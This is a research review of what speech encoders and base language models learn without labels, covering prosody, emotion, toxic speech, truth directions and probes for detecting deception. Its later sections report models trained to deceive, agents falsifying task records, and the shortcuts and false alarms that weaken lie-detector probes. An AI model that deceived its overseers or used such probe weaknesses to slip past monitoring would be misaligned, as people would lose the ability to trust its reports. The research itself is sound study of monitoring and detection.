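Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, let the network learn its units during training. A first group of layers converts the waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds. The training procedure hides about half of these vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, processes the rest and produces a context vector cₜ for each hidden position t. Meanwhile, another module converts the original vector at that position into a unit qₜ, by combining one entry from each of two learned lists of 320. The model has to pick out qₜ from a set that also contains 100 wrong units, and the penalty is

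−log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, and κ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty separates them. A second term encourages the network to use all the units.

The wrong units come from other hidden positions in the same recording, so they share its speaker, its microphone and often its mood. The model therefore can't use any of these directly to identify the right unit. Knowing the speaker may still help it predict how a hidden sound was pronounced, but the penalty encourages this only indirectly.

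*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) created its prediction targets before training. It described each short frame of audio with 39 numbers summarizing its spectrum, grouped similar frames into 100 clusters, and trained a network to predict the cluster of each frame hidden from it. It then grouped that network's sixth-layer activations into 500 clusters and used these as targets for a second round of training. The clusters only roughly approximate speech sounds, but Hsu and colleagues argue that it matters more that the targets are consistent than that they are correct.

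Neither method uses transcripts, but the resulting models need very little transcribed speech to learn to recognize words. Baevski and colleagues pretrained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. It got 4.8% of words wrong on clear recordings, though a separate language model trained on text helped it choose likely word sequences.

### From sound to words

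*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) measured how closely each layer of 11 models corresponded to the sound spectrum, to phones (individual speech sounds) and to words. Early layers matched the spectrum best, and information about phones and words peaked in later layers. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) found that the 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0 represents phones most clearly around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer version, layers 12 to 18 represented word identity about equally well. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 return to representing sound, probably because they have to match units computed from the input. Other probing studies found information about the speaker mostly in the lower layers.

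Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch and probed every layer during training. They scored most probes by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On a task with 38 phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, the best layer scored only 0.18 after 100 training updates, but by the end it reached 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 in HuBERT. A probe for whether a speaker's pitch was high or low for that person already scored about 0.74 after 100 updates and rose only to about 0.85. So most of the phoneme information came from training, whereas pitch was already fairly easy to read from a nearly untrained network. A probe that detects anger through raised pitch may therefore depend little on what the model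 learned in pretraining.

The choice of training targets affects which layers hold which information. In HuBERT, the best layer for phonemes was layer 5 when trained on the first set of clusters and layer 9 when trained on the second, after the same number of updates. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) trained HuBERT with the type of loss used in wav2vec 2.0 and likewise traced the difference between the two models to the repeated clustering.

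Newer models mostly keep masked prediction but change the targets or the audio. WavLM predicts HuBERT's clusters from recordings with added noise and overlapping voices. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes data2vec, which predicts continuous features instead of clusters, and ContentVec, which converts its training speech to a single voice so that the model learns to ignore who is speaking. ContentVec also trains the model to ignore shifts in pitch, so the model could lose some information about tone of voice.

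### What transcripts add and discard

Whisper, the standard comparison, was trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual audio, mainly to produce transcripts. This is language supervision, like training an image model on captions. One might expect Whisper to discard tone, because a transcript of "fine" is the same whether the speaker is delighted or furious.

Whisper retains a surprising amount of information about speaking style. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. On speakers absent from the probes' training data, accuracy rose from about 51% at Whisper's first layer to 83% at its last, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Training on transcripts evidently doesn't require a model to discard tone, and detecting a whisper may even help it recognize the words.

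Koduru and colleagues did not test a self-supervised encoder, but *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0. It added separately computed measures of prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) to each encoder's activations and checked whether a classifier improved. With Whisper, the gain in AUROC fell from 0.040 at the input to 0.0035 within a few layers. With wav2vec 2.0, it stayed below 0.003 throughout. This suggests that both encoders already contained nearly all the prosody useful for this task. However, wav2vec 2.0 scored between 0.95 and 0.98 without the added measures, which left little room for improvement, and other tasks may depend on different aspects of tone.

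Training on transcripts seems to make speech models lose some information about the speaker's voice. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) trained a variant of Whisper to preserve prosody as well as transcribe, and probes on it predicted emotion, speaker identity, pitch and loudness better than probes on the original. The variant's transcripts were also slightly more accurate.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT and Whisper to look for concepts without choosing them in advance. They found features for laughter and whispering. Features from the two models did not correspond, which Aparin and colleagues attribute to differences in training data and objective. They had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept. They consider this effective separation, but that is a large share for a single concept.

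A system built on an encoder may not use tone even when the encoder represents it. Koduru and colleagues also studied audio language models, which connect an audio encoder to a language model. In Qwen2-Audio, linear probes recovered the speaking style with 78% to 80% accuracy throughout the language model's layers, but when the model was asked to describe the tone, its answer matched the style only 19.7% of the time. Another model, Chroma-4B, labeled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing.

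Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly 53.7% of the time, and 93.9% for whispers. Koduru and colleagues credit its additional training to produce speech, which encourages a model to preserve tone. This is plausible, but Qwen2.5-Omni also differs from Qwen2-Audio in its language model and the network connecting it to the encoder. Some of the low scores may also be due to the grading, which had to fit free descriptions into a few categories.

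### Emotion

In *EmoBox*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same emotion tests on nine self-supervised encoders and Whisper. They froze each encoder and trained a classifier with one hidden layer on its final activations, so the probes are not strictly linear. The first three columns below give accuracy averaged over emotions. For the last column, they trained the classifier on one dataset, tested it on another, and averaged the results over 12 such pairs.

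| Encoder | IEMOCAP, acted dialogues | MELD, television series | MSP-Podcast, natural speech | Different dataset, four emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20–25% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 25% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 58.3% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| HuBERT large | 67.4% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 37.6% |
| WavLM large | 69.5% | 28.2% | 18.6% | 38.5% |
| Whisper large v3 | 73.5% | 31.5% | 22.2% | 46.8% |

The chance level for IEMOCAP is a range because Ma and colleagues list five emotions for the dataset, while tests on it often use four.

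Every encoder did well on acted dialogues and only a little better than chance on podcasts. Most emotion datasets are acted, and actors asked to sound angry usually make it obvious. Natural speech is also harder to label, so the drop is not entirely due to the encoders. But the last column suggests that a classifier trained on one set of recordings learns much that is specific to those recordings. With wav2vec 2.0, hardly anything transferred, even though Ma and colleagues kept only test clips on which a separate emotion model agreed with the human label.

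Whisper ranked first on 23 of the 32 datasets, but this doesn't show that training on transcripts helps a model recognize emotion. Its encoder is twice the size of the largest self-supervised one and was trained on far more audio. Using only the last layer also puts wav2vec 2.0 at a disadvantage, since its last layers return to representing sound. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) reports that linear probes on Whisper detected emotion poorly, but it tested much finer distinctions between emotions, which may explain the disagreement.

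The words alone can also indicate the emotion label. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a language model given only the transcripts outscored every speech baseline on MELD but did worse than all the speech encoders on IEMOCAP. *Exploring Wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuning for improved speech emotion recognition* (2021) found a strong correlation between wording and emotion labels in SAVEE, another acted dataset.

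In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) examined the effects of words and tone separately, and compared frozen with fine-tuned models. They used podcast clips that people had rated for arousal (how agitated the speaker sounds) and valence (how positive). They kept one version of wav2vec 2.0 frozen and used the ratings to train only a linear readout on its averaged last-layer activations. In the other version, they also used the ratings to train the transformer layers. They measured agreement with the ratings using a concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

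For arousal, the frozen model scored 0.696 and the fine-tuned one 0.745, so nearly all the information needed to predict it was available without emotion labels. The researchers then replaced each test clip with a neutral synthetic voice reading an automatic transcript, which left emotion only in the words. Arousal scores fell to almost zero for both models. For valence, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.386, but the frozen one scored 0.015. Fine-tuning had taught the model to judge how positive a speaker was from the meaning of the words.

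The frozen model may still have represented that meaning in its middle layers, where a readout on the last layer would not detect it. Fitting a valence readout to each layer of the frozen model would test this.

The model also learned a shortcut from the labels. Adding a negation to a neutral sentence significantly lowered its predicted valence, and negating a negative sentence also lowered it slightly, when it should have raised it. In the training data, clips with more negations tended to have lower valence ratings, and the model had probably learned this correlation.

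### Hostile and toxic speech

A common way to detect toxic speech is to transcribe it and classify the text, which discards the tone. For *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 32,561 clips, about half of them safe, and recorded whether the words, the delivery or both made the others toxic. Their classifier, built on wav2vec 2.0 and fine-tuned on these labels, distinguished toxic from safe clips with 86.3% accuracy, and its balanced accuracy on a different dataset, DeToxy-B, was 72.3%. Guessing would score about 50% on either measure.

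These results show what a model can learn from labels but don't establish what it had already learned without them. Ba and colleagues report no linear probe on a frozen encoder, and they started from wav2vec2-large-960h, which, judging by its name, had already been tuned on transcripts.

In the test of tone, where only the delivery was toxic, the classifier scored between 91.6% and 98.1%, but the test covered sarcasm, horror and sexual content, not threats or abuse. Many clips were harmless sentences that a speech synthesizer read in character voices. The researchers had picked those voices for their likely toxic delivery, so a classifier could do well by recognizing them.

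*ToxicTone* (2025) comes closer to comparing speech encoders trained with and without labels. It covers Mandarin speech with aggressive wording, sarcastic tone or threatening intent, and trains classifiers on features from XLS-R, a self-supervised model, and from SONAR, which represents the meaning of sentences in either speech or text. But the two encoders differ in more than their supervision. No published study seems to compare linear probes for hostility on self-supervised and transcript-trained encoders that learned from the same audio, so it is unknown how much hostility a speech model learns to represent without labels.

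### Deception

Even the fine-tuned results on lying are weak evidence about audio, because the research mostly uses video and the datasets are small. Two competitions, *SVC 2025* (2025) and *SVC 2026* (2026), drew on five public datasets. One contains 121 courtroom clips of 56 speakers, another 325 recordings of 35 people, and a third 1,049 utterances from a game on a television talk show. The largest, DOLOS, has 1,675 clips of 213 people. On a balanced test of 121 clips, random guessing would score between about 41% and 59% 95% of the time.

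A classifier can also rely on speaker and topic instead of signs of lying. If the same person appears in both the training and test clips and mostly lies, the classifier can succeed by recognizing the voice. Witnesses and defendants in court talk about different things, so it may be able to use topic in the same way.

No results seem to be available for a linear probe for deception on a frozen self-supervised speech encoder, or for a matched comparison with Whisper. The best dataset for this is probably the Miami University collection, in which each of 80 people describes someone they like and someone they dislike, once truthfully and once falsely. The speaker's identity and the favorability of the description don't predict whether the description is true, so chance is 50%. A probe that beat chance on new speakers might only be detecting nervousness, so it would still need to be compared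 with a probe for arousal, which frozen encoders represent well.

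## Do base language models represent truth and deception?

Base language models represent whether simple factual statements are true, and post-training changes that representation very little. There is less evidence about whether base models represent deception, because researchers have developed and tested deception probes on post-trained models.

Truth and deception are easy to confuse. Suppose a model writes a story in which a salesman tells a customer that copper bracelets cure arthritis. The statement is false, but the model may not represent it as false. The salesman may be lying, or he may believe what he says. Even if he is lying, the model isn't deceiving a reader who asked for a story. We therefore need separate evidence to show that a model represents a statement as false, that it represents a character as lying, and that it is deceiving its reader.

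| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The statement is false | A check against the world, without looking at the model |
| The model believes it is false | A probe that separates true from false statements even when truth conflicts with likelihood or common opinion, along a direction that changes the model's answers |
| The salesman is lying | A probe that separates characters who knowingly say false things from characters who are mistaken |
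| The model is deceiving someone | Signs that the model believes the statement is false, asserts it in its own voice, and does so because of the effect on the listener |

"Believes" here means only that the model represents a statement as true or false and that its answers depend on that representation. The last claim is the hardest to establish. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, recommends distinguishing strategic deception from merely misleading output by varying the model's incentives and oversight. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever its incentives is probably mistaken rather than deceptive.

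### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without telling a probe which statements are true. They answered each yes-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. From each activation they subtracted the average for its answer word, so that a probe couldn't simply detect "Yes" or "No". They then looked for a linear probe p that respects a rule of logic. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so

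p(x) + p(not x) = 1.

The penalty for one question is

[p(x) − (1 − p(not x))]² + min(p(x), p(not x))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Those averages include models that had already been trained on labeled questions or labeled pairs of sentences. On GPT-J, an ordinary base model, the method scored 61.7%, the model's own answers 56.0% and the labeled probe 78.1%. The method's margin over chance on GPT-J was therefore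 less than half the labeled probe's.

The search also used labels for one step. The penalty doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the test labels to pick the orientation that scored higher. They describe a way to settle this without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

One of their tests came close to separating what a model represents from what it outputs. They placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which tends to make a language model continue with wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

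The main objection is that properties other than truth also obey the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, can be written as a number h that is either 1 or 0. A probe with p(x) = h and p(not x) = 1 − h always gives two numbers that add up to 1, one of which is 0, so its penalty is zero whichever property h represents.

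The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that a linear probe will find them, so the experiments matter more. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Label-free methods did no better than chance on the reviews, and many runs of contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the methods recovered her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

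In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies. Two other label-free methods mostly still gave the right answers, so the result depends on the method as well as the model.

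Some defenders of the approach reply that a model probably has few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict web text. Another reply is to remove distracting features before the search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, so that whatever distinguishes the groups no longer dominates the search.

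Neither reply has solved the problem so far. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 models with no post-training. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political claims from a fact-checking website, nearly all methods followed the claim's political leaning even when the prompt was about its accuracy. These methods included a probe trained with labels on simple comparisons of numbers, so labels from an easy task did not fix the problem.

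Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, adding labels from easy tasks, and normalizing by cluster. Some combinations helped, but none worked reliably. Many of the methods gave predictions about as confident for political opinions, which have no agreed truth value, as for arithmetic.

Base models may represent truth despite these results. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, probes trained with the correct labels still worked well. The information was present, but nothing in the label-free methods favored it over other prominent features. A model can therefore learn a concept without labels even when researchers need labels to find it.

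### True and false directions

Researchers who use labels get clearer results. Marks and Tegmark found that the representation of truth became more general in larger Llama-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

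A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negated versions. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually roughly aligned. The early layers behave as they would if they represented whether two things go together, since "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The later layers must combine that association with the negation.

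Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used the direction by changing activations at the end of a statement. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model labeled examples, followed by a Spanish word and a proposed translation, and measured how strongly it favored "TRUE" over "FALSE". A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model favored "TRUE" for false statements as strongly as it normally did for true ones, or the reverse. A difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the opposite. Because a direction computed from statements about cities also affected judgments about translations, the model seems to use something more general than knowledge of cities.

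However, a direction computed from likely and unlikely nonfactual text also changed the answers, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it classified true statements badly on some datasets. This may be because true translations in the test were also much more likely text than false ones. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and deliberately left out opinions and deception. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

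### When truth directions form

A network that only predicts text has no obvious reason to represent truth, since its training text contains both true and false statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to occur together. For example, a page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to also say that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the rest of the page better if it represents the first claim as false.

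They built a small artificial language to test this. Each sequence has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can predict the second one better if it also works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is in. When there are very many possible attributes, doing so lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

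H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with so small a benefit, a one-layer transformer learned to separate true from false sequences. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500. When every training sequence was true, it did not appear.

The model combines a signal for the attribute it predicts from the subject with a signal for the attribute stated in the text. If the attributes match, parts of the two signals cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector than a mismatch does. The next step rescales all activations to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. This rescaling also makes the model assign higher probability to its memorized facts after a true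 statement.

As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues report that news articles contain pairs of "certain-false" events about twice as often as chance would predict. But labeling schemes of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened. "The bank did not collapse" would contain a certain-false event and could still be a true sentence. The clustering of such events is therefore weak evidence that false claims cluster.

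Their test on a real model is more informative. They used saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, a base model, from different points in its pretraining. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and those before the last one were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly, and how accurately a linear probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

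| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The ability to separate true from false text grew gradually alongside factual knowledge, without the sudden second phase seen in the small model. About three-quarters of the probe's final gain over chance came in the first 14% of training, where chance is the score near 0.5 that an untrained network should get. Individual scores are noisy, and the score dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that the rescaling step created the separation in Pythia, so the mechanism in the artificial language is only one way the separation could arise.

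In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This fits the idea that a base model uses its representation of truth partly to estimate how reliable the current text is. It also shows that a base model can output a falsehood because the surrounding text is unreliable, even when it has learned the correct answer.

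### Truth before and after post-training

Du and colleagues tested how post-training affects these directions. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations and the fully post-trained Instruct version. They computed difference-in-means directions from layer 12 activations at the last token of true and false statements. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

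For steering, the researchers gave the model a prompt with two true and two false statements, each labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabeled statement to judge. According to the main text, they also used these four-example prompts to compute the directions, but according to an appendix, they used the statements alone. The steering score is 0 if the direction has no effect and 1 if it makes the model fully confident in the opposite answer.

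| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model | Steering Instruct with its own direction | Steering Instruct with the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
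| Chemical symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe did about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe, and steering scores differed by at most 0.04. Results for the version trained only on demonstrations were even closer. In a second family, Mistral-7B, the base probe ranged from slightly worse than the post-trained model's own probe to 4.7 percentage points better, and steering scores differed by at most 0.02. By the tests set out at the start of the report, this is strong evidence that post-training kept the base model's truth direction.

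In the cities row, the base probe was more accurate on the Instruct model (almost 96%) than on the base model it came from (about 81%). Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the same direction. But the probe, as Du and colleagues write it, has no adjustable cut-off, so a shift in the average activation could also have raised its accuracy without making truth any easier to detect. AUROC would have distinguished these explanations because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

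Du and colleagues also looked at how the models store facts. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and ran the model on the false statement while replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement. If this made the model lean toward "TRUE", the replaced activation must have carried relevant information. The important activations were at the subject, the object and the last token in both the base and Instruct models. The base and Instruct maps of importance correlated at 0.98 or higher, although some individual positions differed by half the full scale. The correlations probably overstate the similarity, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero.

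Du and colleagues then moved activations between models. Putting the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones. The first claim follows fairly directly, since the post-trained model can still use the base model's activations. The second is less certain, because the base model may fail to use an activation either because it contains something new or because post-training has changed the format of something old. A learned translation between the two sets of activations would help to decide, because it should fix a change of format but not supply a missing representation.

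All these results come from short statements with undisputed answers. Among such statements, the true ones are nearly always also the ones that are widely believed and usual in the training text, so a direction that tracked any of these properties could pass the tests. A better test would use common misconceptions, or results that a model can work out but is unlikely to have read. The data also don't cover statements a model makes about its own actions or plans, which matter most for detecting deception. Even within the existing data, accuracy fell to around 80% on the varied scientific facts.

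### Probes for deception

Researchers usually train deception probes on examples in which they tell a model to lie or give it a role that involves lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one widely used probe on true statements, each presented once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. According to the summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the probe detected strategic deception that it had not been trained on with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999.

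A high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced that probe on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 on role-played deception and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers measured false positives on answers to ordinary requests, which are probably easier to tell from deception than honest answers given under pressure.

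The results are weaker for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of such tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, higher than in the role-play test, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. These false-positive rates are per turn, so if errors were independent, checking every turn of an honest 30-turn task at the 2% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time.

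Gemini models carried out the tasks, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe can therefore show that one model represents falsification in another's behavior, but not that Gemini had an internal state of deceiving anyone.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what eight earlier probes were detecting. They had three post-trained models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the harder test, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt.

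In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for separating true from false answers in Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means that the probe almost always ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

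| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
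| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row matters here because most of the evidence on base models comes from bare statements. A probe trained on such statements did only a little better than chance on conversational answers, while a probe trained on the same facts in chat format did much better. So a model can have a real truth direction that doesn't work as a lie detector.

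The middle rows suggest that several deception probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In their training data, or in the models' post-training, a false answer often also breaks a rule. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions required the wrong answer, and the resulting probe passed every test. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence than its perfect score in the last column, because they had designed the data to remove the shortcut tested there. They expect other shortcuts to remain, and the results of one older probe suggest that they do. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the tests of known shortcuts but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

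Very low scores are also easy to misread as evidence that a model trained to deceive has stopped representing the truth or has learned to hide it. Jayabahu shows another possible explanation with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

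One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, so the bit it told rivals differed from the true bit. In these conversations, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the true bit was clearly readable from the model's activations, even though the first probe's score seemed to show the opposite.

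These problems stem from a shortage of examples whose labels researchers can trust. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluating a detector requires cases that are definitely deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have them. For example, a model instructed to lie makes false statements, but it isn't deceiving the person who gave the instruction.

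*Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to establish what a model believes before testing it for deception. It asks a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if the model always gives the same answer. A hint then pressures the model toward a different answer, and the test counts a switch as deceptive. The transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, so the probe has to use other information. But a model might switch because it takes the hint as evidence and changes its mind. A more informative test would keep the hint equally credible and vary whether the model gains anything by agreeing with it. Asking the question again without the hint wouldn't settle this, because the evidence would be gone too.

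### Can a base model deceive?

None of these deception results comes from a model known to have had only pretraining. Von Klinski and colleagues used only post-trained models. Jayabahu uses "base models" to mean models before the study's own training, so they may already have been post-trained. The closest evidence from pretraining alone is that base models represent the truth of simple statements and that label-free searches can find the opinions of characters such as Alice.

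It is also unclear what would count as deception by a base model. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no reason to lie. This definition relies on the default speaker that post-training gives a model, which a base model lacks. A base model can continue one page as an astronomer and another as a flat-earther, and neither voice is its own. Prompting it with a conversation involving a helpful assistant would produce another character.

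One could instead compare a base model's output with whatever it represents as true across many characters. The two can differ, as they do in Llama-3-8B after false sentences. But treating every such mismatch as deception would include faithful quotations of myths and every novel with a liar in it. Deception also requires an aim to mislead someone. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token, regardless of what a reader comes to believe, so it doesn't directly train the model to have such an aim, though it does train the model to represent characters who have one.

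If someone connects a base model to tools and it continues the text as a dishonest agent, its lies can do just as much harm even though they belong to a character. The distinction between the model lying and a character lying matters mainly for what researchers should look for. In a base model, it makes sense to look for a representation of lying by the current speaker, which post-training could later attach to the assistant.

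Researchers could test for that representation with existing methods. They would write short stories in which a character either knows the truth or is mistaken, and intends either to inform or to mislead the listener. A mistaken character may say something false while being sincere, or something true while trying to mislead. Even in these cases, a truth probe should track whether the statement is true, and a lying probe should track whether the character intends to mislead. If a lying probe fitted to a base model did so on new stories, and also detected the post-trained assistant's own lies without refitting, that would be good evidence that the model learned the concept in pretraining.

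## Do base models represent agents, emotions and characters?

Base models represent what simple characters believe and feel, and post-training seems to reuse many of those representations. It is less clear whether base models have any concept of themselves or of being tested.

### Why predicting text favors modeling its writers

Suppose a web page begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, but to predict the next words, a model has to work out what else such a writer would believe. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses this example in what is probably the first clear statement of why text prediction favors modeling people's minds. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I, which leads to a text U. The training data contains only the texts, whose distribution is

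p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I),

summed over all the beliefs, desires and intentions a writer might have. The start of a text is evidence about all three, and they affect how it continues. A network can therefore predict better by inferring them, even though nobody has labeled them.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author 98% of the time. This is about the best possible score if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap,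 because around 2% of articles would then come from authors who believe both sets but happen to start with five propositions from one. When Andreas gave the network the average starting state for one type of author, it wrote like that type of author 89% of the time.

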